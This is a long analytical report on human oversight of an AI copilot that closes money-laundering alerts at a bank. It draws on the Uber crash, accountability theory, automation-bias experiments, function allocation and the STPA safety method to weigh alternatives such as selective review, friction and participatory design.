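The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also named several contributing factors:

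- Uber's procedures for assessing risk were inadequate, its supervision of operators was ineffective, and it had no adequate way to deal with the complacency that automation causes. The NTSB attributed all three to a poor safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.
- Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee tests of automated vehicles.

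According to other findings, Uber had removed protections. It had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, without fully replacing them, and had cut the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the remaining operator, but Uber rarely checked whether operators followed its procedures.

The legal consequences were uneven for Uber and the operator. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

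The Tempe crash is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. The operator had real control because she could have braked, and watching television at the wheel is a serious lapse under any job design. Uber paid a settlement and the NTSB published the company's failings in detail, so Htin goes too far in saying that the operator became a "liability sponge" that absolved the failures of the design. Prosecutors can also prove negligence more easily against one person in the driver's seat than against a company whose decisions involved many people.

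Still, the operator alone faced criminal punishment, although Uber controlled most of the conditions that made her lapse fatal. After the crash, the company put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's braking system on. The operator couldn't have made any of those changes. Punishing her may deter other operators from watching television, but it gives companies little reason to make such lapses less dangerous.

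### Matching accountability to control

*Taming Artificial Intelligence* (Grote, Parker and Crowston, 2026) proposes a theory of how to avoid this mismatch. People have control when they understand what a system is doing, can predict what it will do and can influence it. They are accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to someone who can question them, judge them and impose consequences. The theory holds that AI is safest when the same people have both, because control enables them to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so.

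Someone may be accountable for an outcome they cannot influence, or may have influence without being accountable. A powerful person can create both situations at once by passing accountability to someone with no control.

At the alert desk, the reviewer signs every closure. Most of what determines how many misses get through is in other hands:

| What affects the misses | Who can change it | What the reviewer can do |
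|---|---|---|
| How readily the copilot escalates | Head of financial crime, with the vendor | Report a pattern and hope for a response |
| Time for each case | Operations manager, who sets quotas and staffing | Take longer and fall behind the quota |
| Records the copilot searches | IT department and vendor | Search by hand, given access and time |
| Whether the bank uses the copilot | Senior executives | Nothing |
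| The decision on one alert | Reviewer | Close or escalate it |

Each of the desk's seven reviewers signs about 1,300 closures a month. Together they let 12 misses through a month, so each reviewer signs roughly 20 wrong closures a year while working at the desk's normal standard. If half of the copilot's misses depend on records it never retrieved, the reviewer could not have caught about 17 of those 20 from the summary. A bank that disciplined reviewers for each wrong closure would be punishing them largely for its own choice of tool.

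The bank could correct the mismatch by giving reviewers more control, such as access to branch records and the right to take longer over a doubtful case. It could also make the operations manager accountable for the share of planted misses the desk catches, and reviewers accountable only for whether they dealt reasonably with the evidence they could see.

The right remedy depends on how far a system adapts by itself. Grote and colleagues think that users can answer for the results of a simple, transparent system. When users can no longer understand the system, accountability should shift to its developers, who can still limit what it does, for instance by restricting face recognition to well-lit photographs. When even the developers cannot predict it, senior management should answer for the decision to build or use it. Having a reviewer sign off on a large language model's output conflicts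 with this approach because it makes the reviewer accountable instead of the developers or senior management.

Their theory is a set of propositions, and they report no test of it. Related research offers some support. One study they cite found that accountability is less stressful for people with more autonomy in their jobs. Others found that accountability reduces biased thinking only when people understand the bias. This is a reason to doubt that holding reviewers responsible is enough to make them more accurate.

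The practical advice is less convincing. Grote and colleagues want developers, users and their managers to negotiate how to share control and accountability throughout a system's life. They recognise that power is unequal, but someone who reviews alerts has little to bargain with against a software company. Shared accountability could also recreate the problem they want to solve, because a regulator may struggle to hold anyone in particular to account when everyone is answerable. The British practice of naming one senior manager avoids this, even if that person controls only part of the system.

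### A supervisor outside the work

Sociotechnical theory supports another objection, that the supervisor role separates control from the work, much as the conventional longwall method of coal mining did by leaving coordination to supervisors from outside the work groups. This objection would apply even if reviewers caught every miss and nobody blamed them unfairly. The comparison is an inference from the coal studies, which contain no evidence about AI.

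Even if the desk's reviewers corrected all 20 misses each month, they would have about 20 more to correct the next month, because reversing a recommendation doesn't change how the copilot searches. If the copilot can't read branch notes, each omission reaches the reviewer as a separate case. In Cherns's terms, the reviewer corrects the variance after it has left its source, and the people who could remove the source may never hear about the problem.

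Green's objection and the sociotechnical one lead to different remedies. Green asks for proof that a person can check the tool, while a sociotechnical designer would change the job so that the people who handle alerts can also change how the tool gathers evidence. Better detection would address much of Green's objection but none of the sociotechnical one.

Regulated firms separate checking from doing to avoid conflicts of interest, and someone can cite this in defence of supervision. Avoiding those conflicts requires reviewers to be independent of the business, but they can still have access to the evidence and the tool's settings. An independent analyst can search the branch's records and propose a change to the copilot without gaining any interest in the customer's profits.

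The comparison with the longwall is limited because much of the trouble there came from groups whose pay arrangements conflicted, and a copilot isn't paid. One change to a copilot's software can also correct the same error in every future case, which no new agreement among miners could do. The objection is strong only where what reviewers find doesn't lead to such changes.

### The case for a human decision-maker

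The best defence of human judgement rests on legitimacy rather than on people being more accurate. Green, who sets out much of this defence before criticising oversight policies, notes that judges, teachers and social workers have to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to individual circumstances that no rule foresaw. Algorithms offer consistency, but a decision about a person's liberty, income or bank account may be legitimate only if someone has considered that person's situation.

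Suppose the bank freezes the bakery's account, and the owner says the flat in Lisbon belonged to her late mother. A person can hear this appeal, ask for the will, notice that the case is unlike any the rules anticipated, and decide that the bank's usual test doesn't suit an inheritance. They can explain the decision in terms the owner can dispute, and a court or employer can later question them about it. Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable because machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Grote and colleagues note that current law also requires a human to answer for an AI system's outcomes.

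On this view, a slightly less accurate process can still be the better one. A customer wrongly frozen out by software, with nobody to approach, suffers the same error as one frozen out by a person who listened, but also loses the chance to be heard. Public trust also matters to a court or a bank, even when the algorithm is right. Green cites studies in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising for an algorithm to evaluate them.

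Each part of the defence depends on conditions that a supervisor role may not meet. An appeal is worth little if the person who hears it has no authority to change the outcome. Green notes that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't afford to pursue it. Reasons count for less if the copilot wrote them and the reviewer only signed them. Supervisors who must answer for outcomes they don't control become a moral crumple zone.

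The claim about unprecedented cases is also weaker now. Green's sources wrote about algorithms that apply predetermined rules, whereas a language model can read an explanation about an inheritance and respond to it. It is still doubtful whether the model would identify the case as one that falls outside the bank's policy and needs someone to make an exception.

Legitimacy is a much better argument for having people make decisions against customers than for having them review the closing of cases, which leaves the customer nothing to appeal. Society has an interest in why cases are closed, but the bank can record and defend its policy without having a person read all 9,330. Reviewing every closure has to be justified mainly by the laundering it detects. Legitimacy supports spending more time on the far fewer cases in which the bank might freeze an account or drop a customer.

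### Full automation with audit, or no copilot

Critics of the supervisor role still have to say what should replace it. At the alert desk, the bank could let the copilot decide and audit a sample of its closures, or it could stop using the copilot:

| Test | Copilot with a reviewer | Copilot alone, with audit | No copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses that get through each month | 12 | About 18 at first | Unknown until the bank measures unaided work |
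| Hearing an appeal | A reviewer is available, but may defer to the copilot | The bank must keep separate staff for it | An analyst who knows the records is available |
| Unprecedented cases | Caught if the summary reveals them | Caught if they fall in the sample | Caught if the analyst notices them |
| Reasons | Often drafted by the copilot | The copilot's alone | The analyst's own |
| Who answers for a wrong closure | The reviewer, though others control more | The managers who approved the system | The analyst and their managers |

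The audit figure assumes that the bank spends the same 933 hours a month on audit that reviewers now spend on closures. At an hour per case, auditors could investigate 933 closures thoroughly, and a random sample of that size would contain about two of the 20 misses. Ordinary review catches eight, so audit is much worse at catching individual misses.

Audit is better at finding causes. In a year, auditors would find about 24 misses and have time to work out what went wrong in each. If half of them involved missing branch notes, giving the copilot access to those notes could prevent up to 10 misses a month, which is more than the reviewers catch. This depends on the bank being able to make the change, and more misses would get through until it did. Automation with audit also leaves no reviewer to blame, so the managers who chose the system would have to defend it.

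Working without the copilot is the best option for giving reasons and for keeping control close to accountability, because the analyst both searches for the evidence and makes the decision. But it takes longer. At 12 minutes a case, 10,000 alerts a month would take 2,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 14 analysts. If the bank hired fewer, they would rush or fall behind. Human decisions can also be biased and inconsistent, which is why many agencies turned to algorithms. Green therefore rejects both full automation and a general return to human judgement.

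He suggests choosing based on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over decisions that need little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In between, people should decide, using the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps them.

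Alert handling contains decisions of both kinds. Closing an alert on a monthly salary payment needs little discretion, so audit may be enough if the copilot meets Green's definition of trustworthy. Freezing the bakery's account needs a lot, so a person should make that decision however good the copilot's record is. Trustworthiness may be the harder condition to meet, because Green's definition requires access to an algorithm's code, training data and development history. A bank that buys its copilot from a vendor will seldom have all three. By Green's standard, the bank should keep people in charge of even routine closures until its own tests show that the copilot improves their decisions.

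## Dividing the work between copilot and staff

A bank has options between having staff read every closure and having them read none. It could leave routine closures to the copilot and give staff the doubtful ones, or have staff look at the evidence before they see the copilot's assessment. Engineers use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks go to people, which to machines and which to both.

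### Lists and levels

The best-known method dates from 1951, when a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts was considering the future of air traffic control. The group wrote 11 statements about what people or machines did better. For example, they judged that machines were faster and more accurate at deductive reasoning and that only people could reason inductively. Taken literally, the method is to assign each task to whichever does it better. Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Language models now do some of the work the group thought people did better, such as weighing a customer's explanation.

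For the alert desk, such a list would probably have the copilot search the records and the reviewer judge the result. But analysts who search the records themselves also learn which systems they haven't checked, and this helps them judge. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) object to all such lists on similar grounds (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation changes the work that remains, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and machines can get along together. That question describes the problem better, but a bank can't use it to decide whether the copilot should close salary alerts by itself.

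Levels of automation describe the division of work in more detail. An early scale by Sheridan and Verplank had ten levels, from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies levels separately to four kinds of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. It proposes judging each choice of level mainly by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill.

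The alert copilot does most of the first two kinds of work and recommends an action, while the reviewer chooses the action and carries it out. The missing branch note is an error in acquiring information, a stage the bank has automated almost completely. A bank can therefore keep a person in charge of the decision but have nobody working at the stage where the worst errors arise.

Jamieson and Skraaning describe a frustrating gap between what models of this kind predict and what happens in practice. They add that function allocation methods assumed that data existed on how well people perform each task. A bank that has never measured its reviewers' hit rate doesn't have those data.

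### What people need to keep control

KOMPASS, a Swiss method for designing automated work, starts with the jobs people will have. One of its developers, Gudela Grote, later co-wrote the theory that control and accountability should belong to the same people. Grote, Waefler and colleagues, in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*, contrast its complementary principle with three common ways of dividing work. The last column applies each to the alert desk:

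| Principle | How it divides the work | Likely result at the alert desk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Whichever is cheaper does the task | The copilot closes most alerts, and nobody counts the loss of know-how |
| Leftover | Automate everything possible and give people the rest | Reviewers approve closures and handle outages |
| Comparison | Whichever is better does the task | The copilot searches, and reviewers supervise a search they can't follow |
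| Complementary | Combine different strengths to do what neither could do alone | The copilot searches widely, and reviewers investigate doubtful cases and change where it searches |

The cost and leftover principles make people's jobs a by-product of technical decisions. The comparison principle leads to the problem Bainbridge described, where people have to check a machine that outperforms them.

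KOMPASS instead sets criteria at three levels. In human–machine interaction, people must be able to understand, predict and influence the automated process. For the individual job, the criteria include a complete task, decisions to make, variety, chances to learn and some control over timing. The work system as a whole should let people correct disturbances at their source, which requires each group's means to match the problems it has to deal with.

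The job of reading two paragraphs and clicking "close" falls short on most of these criteria. The reviewer has the authority to decide but can't see how the copilot searched, does only the last part of the task, and can't correct a search that leaves out branch notes. The same copilot could support a much better job if the bank let reviewers handle whole investigations and change the copilot's settings. Grote and colleagues point out that one technology can create very different work depending on how a firm introduces it.

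KOMPASS comes from industrial automation, and its developers report no comparison between workplaces designed with it and others. They also concede that it gives too little help with the connections between tasks, which is a drawback at a bank where the branch writes the notes and another department reads them. The method is most useful for finding faults in a proposed job, and the bank still has to test whether correcting those faults helps reviewers catch more misses.

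### Evidence before the recommendation

One easy change is to show reviewers the records before the copilot's summary. If people form a view from whatever they read first, the summary should then influence them less.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of customer reviews and an AI summary affected 278 American adults' ratings of four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read a product description and rated the product on a five-point scale. They then saw the reviews and the summary in random order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so some contradicted the reviews.

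A summary moved attitudes about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after them, according to the study's statistical model. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

The effect may be smaller for a copilot that mostly recommends closing alerts, because negative summaries produced most of the difference. Positive summaries, which are closer to a recommendation to close, shifted ratings by an estimated 0.3 points when they came first and 0.16 when they came second. Participants may already have liked the products from the descriptions, which would leave little room for ratings to rise. The experiment also measured influence rather than accuracy, because there was no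 correct rating.

Reviewers also have to read the evidence provided. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people without professional fact-checking training checked claims with help from a language model. They could open the two documents behind each answer without leaving the page. Participants named this evidence as the most useful source, whether the model was right or wrong. But they used it less when the model also wrote an explanation, mostly returning to it when the explanation seemed weak. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people opened at least one link to the evidence only 22–28% of the time.

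A trial run of the fact-checking experiment suggests that time matters as much as layout. Without a time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI system. To study how people used the system, the researchers added a five-minute limit and changed the task to deciding whether to use its answer or do more research. A bank that sets a short quota and asks "do you accept this recommendation?" changes its reviewers' work in similar ways, perhaps unintentionally.

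If reading the records first added one minute to each closure, the desk would need about 155 more hours a month. Reading them first also can't help with the branch manager's note if the copilot chooses which records to show. Warren and colleagues' experiment didn't test whether people notice a missing document, because everyone could see the documents the model had used.

### A first judgement on selected cases

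A bank can go further and have reviewers record their own decision before they see the copilot's. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and expect it to prevent anchoring. The bank can also use these records to see how often the copilot changes reviewers' minds, and in which direction.

Evidence suggests that pre-commitment reduces the influence of bad advice without removing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an independent assessment and then received AI advice. Their performance generally improved, but the study found a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as wrong advice overturning a correct first assessment. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

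*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a trial in which the AI displayed a wrong answer in 120 observations, and the final diagnosis matched that answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the diagnosis had also been wrong without AI, so a first judgement made before seeing the AI's answer would have done little good.

In the other 12, a correct unaided diagnosis became wrong with AI. These figures imply that at most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses were correct, so wrong advice reversed at least 31% of the correct ones. Recording a first judgement could help prevent such reversals, for example if the bank required staff to give a reason for abandoning it.

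Staff can give their opinion first and still benefit from the AI, since the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial also benefited when AI gave the second opinion. The drawback is the extra time. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

First judgements on all 9,330 closures would take about 467 hours a month at three extra minutes a case, while doing a tenth of them would take 47 hours. A bank could reserve them for large or unusual transfers and add a few random cases so that the record includes easier ones too. Reviewers under pressure may still write "close" without looking at the case, since that is nearly always right.

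### Abstention and missing records

A copilot can also decline to give a recommendation when it is unsure. It might show the bakery's records with a message that the reviewer should decide alone. The reviewer then has no recommendation to anchor on in the cases where anchoring would probably do the most harm.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians from nine US states who treat hospitalised patients. Each first judged three cases without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only the accurate ones. When the system withheld a prediction, clinicians had to acknowledge that they should make their own assessment. Withholding wrong predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss something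 that is there.

For an alert desk, false negatives are the more serious error. Clinicians may have taken a lack of output from the system as a sign that it had found nothing, and a reviewer could read "no recommendation" the same way. The message should therefore explain why there is no recommendation, for example "the payment reference and the customer's file conflict".

The experiment also tested abstention under easier conditions than a bank would offer, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A real copilot has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. It may detect a contradiction between two records, but if it never finds the branch manager's note, the sale of a flat will look like a good explanation.

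Showing which records are missing addresses this problem more directly. In its summary, the copilot would list each kind of record it expected to use and state whether it found one, searched and found none, or couldn't search. The untested design for medicines by Neves and colleagues similarly records where an official document gives no information. Each claim in their system comes in an "Evidence Pack" that links it to a dated version of its source. A human curator has checked each pack. The system holds more than 16,000 official documents but only 38 packs, covering five medicines, which suggests that curation takes a lot of work.

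A list of gaps also has to differ from case to case. If every summary includes the line "branch notes: not searched", the line is true but doesn't help a reviewer tell the bakery from thousands of ordinary customers. Checking the notes for every closure by hand, at three minutes each, would take about 467 hours a month. If the branch system instead showed the copilot only whether a note existed, and 5% of closures had one, reviewers could check those 467 cases in about 23 hours. Giving the copilot the full notes might be better, but the bank may have privacy reasons to restrict them.

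The list can't include kinds of record that nobody has thought of. If it looks complete, it could even stop a reviewer from wondering what else to check, so staff need a way to add new entries.

### Friction where errors are costly

A little friction can make people think, though most software tries to make every step easy. Mitchell and colleagues describe systems that prompt reviewers to say what evidence would change their minds, require a check before an action with serious consequences, or offer alternatives instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. They also suggest batch review, in which an agent finishes a related set of steps and presents all the changes together.

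Such prompts have experimental support, though not from alert desks. Wang and colleagues cite a diabetes prediction study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Before a reviewer closes the alert on the bakery's £180,000 transfer, a bank might ask, "What, apart from the payment reference, supports this explanation?" To answer, the reviewer would look for a record the summary didn't mention.

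If reviewers had to answer the same question on routine salary payments, they would soon paste in the same answer each time. If a proper answer takes two minutes, asking only about the 200 largest transfers each month would take about 7 hours, and reviewers would see the question rarely enough to take it seriously. But launderers can split a large transfer into small ones, so size shouldn't be the only trigger.

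Friction may also be unpopular. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their over-reliance. A bank that judges a copilot by staff satisfaction or speed would then tend to remove the features that make reviewers more careful. With batch review, reviewers see the steps only after the agent has taken them, so it suits draft changes to a file much better than emails to a customer.

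### Letting staff change local rules

The features so far help a reviewer with one case at a time, but letting staff change the copilot's local rules can correct many future cases at once. This follows Cherns's principle of controlling variances near their source. After finding two or three closures like the bakery's, reviewers might add a rule that a payment reference alone never explains a transfer above £50,000.

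This feature has the weakest evidence. Older studies found larger productivity gains with autonomous work groups, but those groups were not adjusting AI systems, and recent copilot trials have concentrated on what appears on the screen. Mumford also reports that at Volvo's Kalmar car plant, self-managing groups separated by space or time found it harder to coordinate. Similarly, three alert desks, each with its own rules, could treat the same bakery differently.

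Staff could also write rules to shorten their queue. A rule that closes all alerts on transfers between relatives would save hours, but it would also close alerts on launderers who move money through family members. As a safeguard, the bank could let reviewers make the copilot more cautious on their own authority, up to a limit on the extra work, but require approval from someone independent of the desk for any rule that closes more alerts. The limit is needed because 300 more escalations a month would take 600 hours to investigate. Before either kind of rule takes effect, the bank can run it on last month's 10,000 alerts to see which recommendations change.

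### Reading only the riskiest tenth

These features make each case take longer, so the bank can use them only if people read fewer cases. Suppose the bank ranks the copilot's 9,330 closures by risk and reviewers read only the top tenth. The table is based on the assumptions that this tenth contains 14 of the 20 misses and that reviewers with 20 minutes a case and access to the underlying records catch 60% of the misses they see.

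| | Read every closure | Read the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Closures read | 9,330 | 933 |
| Misses among them | 20 | 14 |
| Minutes per case | 6 | 20 |
| Share of those misses caught | 40% | 60% |
| Misses caught | 8 | about 8 |
| Reading time | 933 hours | 311 hours |
| Wrong reversals, at 1% of correct closures | 93 | 9 |

The bank catches as many misses in a third of the time. One in 67 of the cases reviewers read is also a miss, instead of one in 467. The estimate of wrong reversals may be too low, because the riskiest closures look suspicious even when they are correct. If reviewers wrongly reversed 5% of them, investigating the roughly 46 reversals at two hours each would bring the total to about 403 hours, still well below the 1,119 hours needed to read every closure.

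The 6 misses outside the top tenth have no chance of being caught. The result also depends on the ranking, and the figure of 14 may be too optimistic. If the ranking were no better than chance, only 2 misses would fall in the top tenth, and reviewers would catch about one.

A ranking by the copilot's own estimate of risk would probably repeat its errors. Suppose again that 10 of the 20 misses depend on records the copilot never retrieved. It would have no basis for ranking these above ordinary closures, so only about one would land in the top tenth by chance. Even if the ranking placed all the other 10 there, the total would be 11 rather than 14, and reviewers would catch 6 or 7. If it placed 7 of them there, reviewers would catch about 5. The result could be worse, because a plausible false explanation, such as the sale of a flat, may lead the copilot to rank a miss below the average closure.

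To reach 14, the ranking must use information that the copilot didn't, such as whether a branch note exists, how often the customer has triggered alerts before, or a different model's output. In the sanctions test described earlier, a simple rule about birth dates caught listed people whom the language models had cleared, so the second source needn't be sophisticated. As part of monitoring after launch, the bank should also have staff read some closures chosen at random, because the ranking can't show which cases it places too low.

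People may also make the same mistakes as the AI. In the lung pathology trial, most of the AI's errors that ended up in the final diagnosis were on cases that pathologists also got wrong without the AI. The 60% hit rate therefore needs to be tested separately on the kinds of cases the ranking selects.

Selective review also changes the reviewers' jobs. The 311 hours are full-time work for about two people, whereas reading every closure occupied nearly seven. The remaining jobs are much better by the KOMPASS criteria because they include whole investigations and time to think. But fewer people at the bank would know what ordinary alerts look like, so it would have to provide that experience through training and rotation. If the bank kept four reviewers, the extra two could work on random cases, local rules and the causes of repeated errors.

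### Staff as designers

Reviewers are likely to know about the branch notes before anyone at the vendor does. Participatory design involves them in designing the system while the bank can still change it.

Enid Mumford developed a method for this called ETHICS (Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems). In the 1980s projects she describes, future users at all levels joined design groups and reconsidered their department's jobs and work processes before the new system arrived. Systems analysts advised them on technical matters. The groups tried to give human and technical needs equal weight, and introduced teamwork, broader skills and some self-management.

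The projects took place at Rolls Royce, the chemical company ICI and several major British banks and hospitals. One of the largest was at the Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker. It used participative design for XSEL, an early expert system that helped sales staff choose the parts for a customer's computer and so, like today's copilots, advised people who dealt with customers. Mumford reports that firms completed and implemented these projects successfully, but she took part in such projects herself and does not compare them with systems designed in the usual way.

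OCBC, the Singapore bank with the system for finding money mules, is a current example of consultation with a narrower aim. Analysts' trouble with charts influenced what the tool displayed. That was useful, but an ETHICS group would also have discussed how many cases each analyst should handle and who could change the model's threshold.

A design group for the alert desk might include reviewers, a branch employee, an engineer from the vendor and someone from the independent risk function. If seven reviewers each spent half a day a week on it for 12 weeks, it would take about 294 hours of their time. The group would be most useful before the bank signs a contract, while the bank can still ask the vendor to connect the branch system. Grote and colleagues recommend that such a group start with an expert analysis of the existing work and discuss its approach to design before settling on requirements.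 Otherwise the group may just adapt the old jobs to the new software.

Participation has failed in predictable ways. Mumford reports that in Denmark different groups of employees wanted different solutions, and that change was extremely difficult when firms were laying workers off. Reviewers who expect selective review to cut their desk from seven people to two have an incentive to argue that every closure needs reading, and managers won't know whether to believe them. Promising to protect jobs before the design work starts would make the reviewers' advice more honest, but it would also give up some of the savings. Critics of West Germany's programme to humanise work complained that it left everything to the unions and excluded workers on the shop floor. A bank could make the same mistake by inviting only team leaders to take part in the design.

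Staff preferences are also a poor guide to some design questions. The shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment underestimated how much the AI summaries influenced them, and users may dislike steps that slow them down but help them. Reviewers are good judges of which records matter, which rules cause repeated work and what makes the job tolerable. But a test with known errors is a better way to decide whether the summary should come before or after the evidence.

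### Discretion and documented procedures

Any design that relies on reviewers' judgement conflicts with regulators' demand for documented procedures. Under the principle of minimal critical specification, designers should set only a few rules, because nobody can foresee every case. But an examiner who visits the bank two years later wants to know what the reviewer was supposed to do and whether they did it, and both are easy to check against a detailed list of steps.

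Detailed procedures also make it more likely that two bakeries with the same facts get the same treatment. They help new reviewers and protect those who followed the rules but still missed something. If the bank removes the steps but keeps punishing reviewers for wrong closures, giving them more discretion shifts blame down to them.

But a long procedure can distract a reviewer from what is odd about a case. Suppose all 12 steps concern payments and the account-opening form. A reviewer can complete and document every step for the bakery's transfer, then close the alert correctly under the procedure, without asking whether the owner ever had a flat to sell. The file would probably satisfy an examiner. Adding a step about property would cover this case but not the next unusual one.

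A possible settlement is to fix the limits, the records and the rules for escalation, and leave the method of inquiry open:

| | The bank fixes | The reviewer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | A payment reference alone can't justify closing a large transfer; no contact that could warn a suspect | Which other evidence to look for |
| Records | The file must list the systems searched, the evidence found, what remains unknown and the reasons for the decision | The order of the search and which colleagues to ask |
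| Escalation | Which findings require escalation, to whom and how soon | Whether to escalate a case that meets none of the triggers |

Under these rules, one reviewer might search the branch notes and learn that the owner rents her home. Another might call the branch manager, and a third might look for the mortgage or tax payments that property owners usually make. Although their methods differ, an examiner could follow each inquiry from the file. The record of what remains unknown also helps the next person who opens the case.

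This is still a documented procedure, so the conflict with regulators may be smaller than it looks. The Basel Committee lets a bank defend an alternative to automated monitoring with evidence that it works. A bank could defend open inquiry in the same way, for example with results from test cases. Some steps, such as reporting a suspicion to the authorities, remain outside this arrangement because the law prescribes them.

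This arrangement is harder to supervise than a checklist. An examiner has to judge whether an inquiry was reasonable, which takes more skill than counting completed steps, and two examiners may disagree. Entries in required fields can also become stock phrases, particularly if the copilot drafts them. The software should therefore log the systems a reviewer opened, and the reviewer should write the reasons. The bank can give new staff the 12 steps as guidance and let them depart from it as they gain experience.

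The bank can use experiments to decide which rules are essential. It could give two groups of reviewers the same old cases with known outcomes, and have one group follow the full procedure and the other follow only the fixed rules. If the second group catches fewer misses or treats similar customers very differently, some of the omitted steps belong among the fixed rules. If it does as well or better, the bank can show its supervisor evidence for a shorter procedure.

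## How firms and regulators control the system above the reviewer

Managers and regulators can't watch every decision at an alert desk, so they control the desk indirectly, through quotas, budgets, software settings and rules, and learn the results from reports. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, and Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, developed models of this kind of control to explain accidents.

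### Pressure towards the limit of safety

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats risk management as a control task that runs through several levels of society. Legislators pass laws, regulators turn them into rules for an industry, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff carry out the plans. Each level adds details that the level above couldn't know. Information travels upwards as work logs, incident reports and reviews. Technology changes fastest and law slowest. A vendor can change a copilot overnight, but Rasmussen notes that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules.

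Staff can usually do a job in many ways that meet its formal goals. Rasmussen pictures these options as a space bounded by bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and staff save effort to avoid exhaustion, so practice drifts towards the limit of safety.

Suppose reviewers at the alert desk start with 20 minutes per case. One finds that the branch system rarely holds anything useful and stops opening it for ordinary customers. Colleagues copy the shortcut and clear the queue early, so the manager cuts the allowance to 15 minutes. Nobody has noticed any harm, but the reviewers no longer have time to look for the note about the bakery's owner.

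Rasmussen found this pattern in reports on several disasters, including the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in different departments had each tried to be cost-effective in their choices about loads, passenger numbers, schedules and crew routines, but none of them could see how the choices combined.

He doubted two common remedies, extra safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to use up an extra margin, as drivers may do when they get anti-lock brakes, and campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people learn to work near it. At the alert desk, a manager who wanted to shorten reviews would first have to see how that affected the share of misses the reviewers caught.

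Rasmussen also matched the method of control to the hazard. He wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." A factory can count minor injuries to see whether safety is improving, but meltdowns are too rare and too serious to use that way, so a nuclear plant's managers monitor each defence separately. Missed money laundering is common enough to count but mostly hidden, so the bank also has to monitor its defences.

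### Control loops from the reviewer to the regulator

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), helps find where that measurement is missing. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a model of the process, which for a person means their beliefs about what is going on. If the model is wrong, the action may be unsafe even though nothing has broken.

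One of Leveson's examples is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded, which the software requirements didn't mention. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected and the software had followed its requirements.

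STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, draw the control loops, identify unsafe actions, and work out what could cause each one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four ways an action can be unsafe. A controller can fail to take it, take it when it is dangerous, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists mistaken beliefs, flawed decision rules, incorrect feedback and failed sensors among the causes.

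At the alert desk, the loss is that the bank handles criminal money, and the dangerous condition is a suspicious alert that stays closed. The table gives one example for each controller:

| Controller | Unsafe action | Mistaken belief | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Closes the alert on the bakery | The sale of a flat explains the transfer | What later emerged about closed alerts |
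| Risk function | Keeps a quota that it set when alerts were simpler | Reviewers still have time to check | The share of misses that reviewers catch |
| Vendor | Tells the bank about an update only after installing it | The update won't affect this bank's cases | Wrong closures at the banks that use the copilot |
| Regulator | Doesn't ask whether reviewers catch errors | Complete files mean that oversight works | Results of tests on the reviewers |

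These gaps compound each other because reviewers who never learn about their misses can't report them to the risk function, which then can't pass them on to the vendor or the regulator.

Leveson and Thomas also look for feedback that reaches someone who can't act on it. If reviewers complain about the branch notes to a team leader with no say over the copilot, their complaints lead to no correction. Two controllers may also give conflicting instructions, for example if the bank sets the copilot to escalate more readily in the same week that a vendor update makes it escalate less.

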